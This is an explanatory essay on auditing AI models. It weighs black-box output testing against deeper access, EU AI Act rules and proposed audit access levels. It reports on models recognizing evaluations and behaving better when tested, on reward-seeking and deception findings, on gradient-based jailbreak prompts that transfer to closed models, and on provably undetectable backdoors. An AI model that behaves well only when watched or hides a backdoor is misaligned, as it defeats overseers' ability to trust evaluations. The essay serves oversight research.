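The election office can reject ExampleChat 4 on its answers alone because the office's requirement concerns only those answers. Other requirements concern the system that produces the answers. For example, a government may want to know whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon if its safety filters were removed, or whether it behaves as well in ordinary use as it does in a test. Developers and researchers disagree about how much an outsider can learn about this by questioning the model.

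### The case against black-box audits

Casper and colleagues argue that an auditor who can only send inputs and read outputs will miss important faults, for four main reasons.

A model with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens can receive $10^{100}$ different 20-token prompts, far too many to test. Testers have to guess which ones matter, so they tend to miss faults that only an unusual prompt brings out. An auditor with the weights can't try every prompt either, but can search more efficiently by computing *gradients*, which show how small changes to the input would affect the chance of a forbidden answer. Some of the prompts this search finds look like gibberish, and a human tester would be very unlikely to think of them.

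This argument is strong against claims that a model never does something, but weak against claims about how often it fails on a defined set of questions. Gradients also help less with language models than with image classifiers, because text changes in whole tokens rather than gradually. Casper and colleagues acknowledge that prompts written with human help are among the most effective attacks on language models. Outsiders can also compute an attack on an open model and try it on a closed one, which has worked against GPT-4 and Claude 2.

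An outside auditor also can't test the parts of a system separately, as engineers normally would. But Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, warn against judging a whole system by one of its parts. A model that refuses harmful requests in a chat may still cause harm inside software that chains many requests together, and a model with worrying abilities may pose little risk in a system with good controls. An auditor needs to test both the parts and the whole.

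Results depend on which prompts the auditor chooses. A system can pass simple statistical tests for discrimination and still reason in a biased way. A developer who knows the test questions can correct the model's answers to them without fixing the underlying flaw. Deeper access reduces this problem but doesn't remove it, since someone still has to decide what to look for inside the model.

Explanations of a model's behavior based only on its outputs are unreliable. A model asked why it gave an answer will write a plausible reason, but that reason may have little to do with the computation behind the answer. Casper and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that might pander to its users' politics. A tester can compare its answers to self-described liberals and conservatives, but only on the questions the tester thought to ask. An auditor who can read the model's *activations*, the intermediate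 numbers it computes, can train a small program to guess the user's politics from them. If the program can't, that is better evidence that the model doesn't pander than similar answers to both groups would be.

That result would be convincing, but it is hard to imagine getting it from a current model. Any capable model that has just processed "I'm a conservative" almost certainly represents that fact somewhere in its activations. Finding this representation wouldn't show that it affects the answers. To test that, the auditor would have to alter the relevant activations and see whether the answers changed.

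The paper's evidence for white-box methods comes largely from image classifiers and open language models. In January 2026, Charnock and colleagues wrote that no outside evaluator had yet tried these methods on a closed model. The claim that they would reveal much more about Claude or Gemini is plausible, but it is an extrapolation from other models.

### The case for testing outputs

In 2021, when the EU was consulting on its draft AI Act, Google argued that there would always be "better methods for verifying the performance of an AI system" than access to source code, such as input/output auditing. Casper and colleagues quote this claim and call it unsubstantiated. Google's *Recommendations for Regulating AI* argues more fully that source code may give little insight into why a system made a particular decision, and that disclosing it could help attackers and expose trade secrets. Google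 also wants reviewers to examine complex systems as a whole, and independent auditors to concentrate on how a company manages risk.

Google is right about source code and performance. The code that runs a language model mostly describes general arithmetic, and the model's particular behaviour comes from its weights. Nobody could work out from the code how many registration deadlines a chatbot gets right, but asking it a few hundred questions measures this directly. Testing outputs is also the best way to check whether answers to a given set of prompts name a hotline, stay polite or avoid recommending a candidate.

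Google compared outputs with source code, while Casper and colleagues' case rests mainly on weights, activations, fine-tuning and company records. They are right that outputs alone can't settle why a model gives an answer, what it could do under other conditions, or whether it has a fault that ordinary prompts don't bring out. Both sides have an interest in the outcome. Google would have to open its systems to auditors if deeper access were required, and three of the paper's authors worked at Apollo Research, an organization that tests models for covert misbehaviour and wants to base its evaluations on model internals.

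EU law partly follows Google's order of preference. Under Article 74 of the AI Act, authorities can see the source code of a high-risk system only if they need it to assess compliance, and only after tests and documents have proved insufficient.

### A refusal may come from the model or from a filter

Suppose a user asks a chatbot how to grow a dangerous bacterium, and the reply is "I can't help with that." The model may have learned in training to refuse, it may have been following an instruction in the system prompt, or a separate filter may have blocked the request. The cause doesn't matter to a school that wants to know whether pupils can get the information, but it does matter to a government estimating the damage if someone stole the weights, because a thief could run the model without the filters.

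If the model alone would answer a share *m* of dangerous requests, and the filters let through a share *g* of those answers, the share that a tester sees is

$$a = m\,g$$

Suppose the tester gets an answer to 0.5% of the requests. The model itself might answer only 0.5% of them (*m* = 0.5%), with filters that block nothing. Or it might answer every request, with filters that block 99.5% of the answers. Further queries to the released product cannot distinguish these cases unless the provider reveals which refusals came from a filter, as Anthropic does when it labels answers from Fable 5's substitute models.

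With the filters off, the tester can measure *m* directly. If *m* is 10%, the filters let through 5% of the model's answers. This still doesn't show how many requests the model could answer, since it may be able to answer many that it refuses. To measure that, the tester needs a version of the model that wasn't trained to refuse.

### A failed task may show inability or poor prompting

A correct solution proves that a model can do a task, but models also fail at tasks they can do. The June 2023 snapshot of GPT-4 did badly at counting happy numbers largely because it no longer wrote out the steps. *Elicitation* means getting a model to show its full ability, for example with better prompts, tools or more attempts. A model that solves a problem on 10% of its attempts has a 41% chance of solving it at least once in five tries.

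Developers can voluntarily sign the EU's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) to show that they comply with the AI Act. According to a summary by the Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, signatories must use elicitation methods that are at least state of the art and put in as much effort as people who might misuse the model could. Developers can do this by allowing more computing time per answer, providing better tools, fine-tuning the model or improving prompts.

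An outsider can do much of this with an ordinary account. Fine-tuning is a stronger test, because a small number of examples can bring back harmful abilities that a developer had tried to train away. But if a model succeeds after fine-tuning, the examples may have either revealed an ability or taught it. A sensible control is to fine-tune a model known to lack the ability on the same examples. If that model also succeeds, the examples probably taught the task.

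Elicitation takes time. Charnock and colleagues report that outside evaluators had about a week with Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 before their release, while under the Code at least 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations. With three weeks or less, evaluators usually can't design new tests or repeat ones that went wrong. A report that a model "failed" should therefore state how many attempts the model had, with which prompts and tools, and how long the evaluators worked.

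### Good behaviour may depend on recognizing a test

Models can often distinguish tests from real use. Apollo Research reported this in a March 2025 note, *Claude Sonnet 3.7 (often) knows when it's in alignment evaluations*. GPT-5.2 could also distinguish them when OpenAI's researchers gave it records to sort.

Recognizing a test affects a model's score only if the model then behaves differently, but in that case the score can be badly wrong. Suppose a model recognizes 99% of tests and behaves perfectly in those, but misbehaves in 5% of the conversations it takes to be real. The evaluator will record misbehaviour in 0.05% of the test conversations, or one in 2,000. In ordinary use, the rate will be close to one in 20.

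There is some evidence that recognizing a test affects a model's behaviour. According to Charnock and colleagues, Apollo raised this concern about the low rates of deception it found in Claude Sonnet 4.5. Anthropic's system card for that model, a published report on its abilities and risks, describes an experiment that required access to the model's activations. Researchers suppressed internal signals associated with recognizing a test, and in some scenarios the model misbehaved more often. This suggests that part of its good behaviour depended on recognizing the test, but not that most of it did.

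The problem may also make progress harder to judge. Apollo observed in July 2026 that visible misbehaviour was declining in the leading models, and asked whether they were becoming better behaved or just better at doing what they expect a grader to reward. Its researchers found that the reinforcement learning that developers use on their released models increases this reward-seeking. An outsider can't tell which explanation is right just from a drop in the rate of misbehaviour between one model and the next.

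Outsiders can build tests from real conversations. If the provider shows the model's *reasoning trace*, the text it produces while working towards an answer, they can also search the trace for remarks about being tested. Such a remark is good evidence that the model noticed the test, but the absence of one proves little, because a model can respond to signs of a test without mentioning them.

### Planted behaviours that querying cannot find

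A *backdoor* is a change to a model that has no effect until the input contains a secret trigger. Goldwasser, Kim, Vaikuntanathan and Zamir (2022) proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that whoever trains a classifier can hide a backdoor from a tester who can only send queries. With any feasible number of queries, the tester has practically no chance of finding even one input on which the altered classifier differs from the original.

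The proof uses *digital signatures*, codes that only the holder of a secret key can produce but that anyone can check. In the altered classifier, the trigger is a valid signature, so finding one without the key would mean forging it. If a random input had a 1 in $2^{128}$ chance of containing a valid signature, a tester who sent a billion inputs a second for a billion years would have about one chance in ten trillion of finding one. Smarter search methods would also fail, as long as the signatures are secure.

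The result depends on several assumptions:

- Secure digital signatures exist, which cryptographers widely believe and much of the internet relies on.
- The tester has limited computing power and never sees an input that contains the trigger.
- Somebody planted the behaviour deliberately and kept the key secret.

The proof is about classifiers, but the same reasoning should apply to any model that can carry out the signature check. An evaluator therefore can't certify, from answers alone, that a model contains no planted behaviour. The proof is not evidence that any commercial chatbot contains such a backdoor, and it doesn't cover accidental faults, which no secret key hides and which testers regularly find.

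An auditor who can inspect the network has a better chance, because the network contains the part that checks the signature. But for two simple types of network, the same researchers built backdoors that, under further cryptographic assumptions, even someone with the whole network and its training data cannot detect. The best protection against deliberately planted backdoors may therefore be to check who could change the model and what they did. Apollo argued in July 2026 that third parties should routinely assess training runs.

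### What each kind of access adds

| Access | What it can help settle | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning traces | Whether the model mentioned a test or decided to refuse | Influences that the trace leaves out |
| Versions without filters or refusal training | Whether a refusal came from a filter, the model's training or a lack of knowledge | Whether the released version is otherwise the same |
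| Token probabilities | How close the model came to a different answer | The chance of a long answer with many possible wordings |
| Fine-tuning | Whether an ability lies dormant | Whether the examples revealed it or taught it |
| Activations and gradients | Whether an internal signal affects behaviour; whether unusual prompts cause failures | Whether the auditor has interpreted the signal correctly |
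| Company documents | Whether test questions were in the training data; what the company's own tests found | Whether the documents are complete and accurate |

Even slightly deeper access, such as token probabilities, can greatly reduce the number of queries an evaluator needs. If each answer is a single token, one query gives the model's probability of passing, with at least the precision of ten repeated answers. This method does not work for answers several paragraphs long.

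Charnock and colleagues point out that one kind of access often can't replace another. An auditor who has the complete training data and a detailed description of the model may still miss a backdoor that white-box methods could find. But documents can answer questions that would take a great deal of work to settle by experiment. For example, the system prompt may show at once that a chatbot refused because of an instruction.

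### Proposed levels and current rules

In January 2026, Charnock and colleagues proposed three levels of access for outside evaluators. Each adds to the one before.

| Level | Access to the model | Information from the company | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Queries with filters on or off; versions without refusal training; reasoning traces | System prompt; topics in the training data; short statements about internal tests | At least 20 business days |
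| AL2 | Token probabilities; fine-tuning; the filters' responses | Detailed methods of internal tests; settings and tool configurations | At least 20 business days |
| AL3 | Activations and gradients; full access to the filters | Detailed breakdown of the training data; full internal test reports | More than 20 business days |

AL1 counts as black-box access, but it includes far more than a newspaper or hospital gets with a paid account. Most of the evaluations in the earlier sections relied on less access than AL1, the lowest level, provides.

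The EU Code requires companies to give outside evaluators "appropriate" access. This can mean "best practice", "the state of the art" or "more innovative" methods, which Charnock and colleagues match to AL1, AL2 and AL3 respectively. They admit that the Code is open to interpretation and that following best practice may not be enough to comply with it. A summary by the Future of Life Institute (2025) lists activations and gradients as examples of adequate access, while Charnock and colleagues place full access to them beyond the state of the art. A company could therefore argue that AL1 is enough for its model, while an evaluator could cite the Code's examples to ask for much more. Companies can also skip outside evaluation if the model is demonstrably as safe as an earlier one, or if they can't find an evaluator after reasonable efforts.

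*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) lets the European Commission demand access to a general-purpose model's weights, source code and hosting systems, up to everything the provider's own employees can use. It took effect on August 10, 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*. The Commission can appoint independent experts to carry out the evaluation, but the regulation gives other outside evaluators no access.

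The Future of Life Institute (2026) supported the broad powers in the draft regulation, but BSA, a software industry association, objected that employee-level access was too open-ended. BSA also opposed letting the Commission have a provider's logs disabled, because the provider could then not verify how the Commission had used its access. Logs help protect the weights, but they can also show the provider which questions the evaluators asked. The final text keeps both powers, but access must suit the objectives of the evaluation, and the Commission can have logs disabled only as far as the integrity and confidentiality of its work require.

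In the United States, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to hire outside auditors by December 31, 2026, according to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due a month later. Meeting the deadline will show only that each company has an auditor. The value of the audits will depend on what the auditors can see, how long they have and whether they can publish unwelcome findings.

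Brundage and colleagues propose a four-level scale to help readers judge such audits. At the lowest level, auditors spend a few weeks or months examining one system, mostly through an API, and rely heavily on the company's own statements. Brundage and colleagues call this the peak of current practice. The next level takes months and includes partial access to the model's internals, interviews with staff and a check that some of the company's internal tests took place as described. Auditors could rule out serious deception by the company only at the highest level, and the two highest levels were not yet feasible in January 2026. If the six companies' auditors publish their level of access along with their conclusions, readers will at least know how much a favourable report depends on trusting the company.

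### Security and staffing costs

Developers have good reasons to be careful about outside access. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) identifies seven security risks, drawing on workshops and consultations with 39 experts. The risks include theft of the model, tampering, stolen passwords and access that stays open after the evaluation ends. The report describes a deadlock in which developers restrict access for security reasons and evaluators then lack the information they need. Google supported the project, but the report doesn't argue for keeping evaluators out.

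Different kinds of access carry different risks. A version without refusal training could help a malicious evaluator plan a cyberattack, though it doesn't expose the weights. Token probabilities can reveal details of a model's architecture. Activations may let an attacker reconstruct some of the weights, so withholding the weights file doesn't by itself keep them safe.

Casper and colleagues suggest running the analysis on the developer's own servers or bringing auditors into a secure room at the company. They compare this with nuclear safeguards, for which the International Atomic Energy Agency employs more than 300 inspectors. They also argue that auditors may leak less know-how than employees do, since rival companies regularly hire each other's researchers. The comparison with employees is reasonable for trade secrets, but a single theft of the model's weights could do permanent damage,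 and nobody has measured how often outside access would lead to theft.

Staff time may be the tighter limit. Someone at the company has to set up access, watch for misuse and answer questions, often just before a release, when staff are busiest. A longer evaluation can also delay the release, or leave evaluators testing a different version from the one the public gets. Charnock and colleagues suggest standard terms and a dedicated contact person, and think the leading companies could provide AL2 today.

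The first steps beyond public access bring the most benefit for the effort and risk involved. Letting a trusted evaluator switch off the filters and read the reasoning traces would settle many disputes about refusals, with little risk of exposing the weights. Activations and gradients are harder to provide safely, and access to them is justified mainly when a release decision depends on whether the model has a dangerous ability or behaves well only when it recognizes a test.

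### What white-box methods still cannot establish

An auditor with full access to a model's weights still won't fully understand the model. Researchers have explained in detail how networks do some simple tasks, but nobody yet knows how to analyze a large model thoroughly. If an auditor looks for an internal sign of deception and finds none, the model may not be deceptive, or the auditor may have looked for the wrong sign. White-box searches can find failures that ordinary prompts miss, but they can't try every input either.

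An audit of one model also reveals little about the company's other systems. Brundage and colleagues note that developers keep many versions, including research models and internal tools with broader permissions than the public product. A careful audit of the public product could miss a riskier system that only employees use. The findings may go out of date within days if the company adds a tool or loosens a filter, so Brundage and colleagues recommend that auditors state the assumptions behind their conclusions, and that the conclusions expire when those assumptions no longer hold.

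White-box methods are unsuited to many everyday criteria. Activations might show that ExampleChat 4 represents October 13 as the registration deadline, but not whether the state still uses that date. Even with complete access to the model, an auditor would need the official deadlines and a realistic set of voters' questions to find out how often it misleads people.
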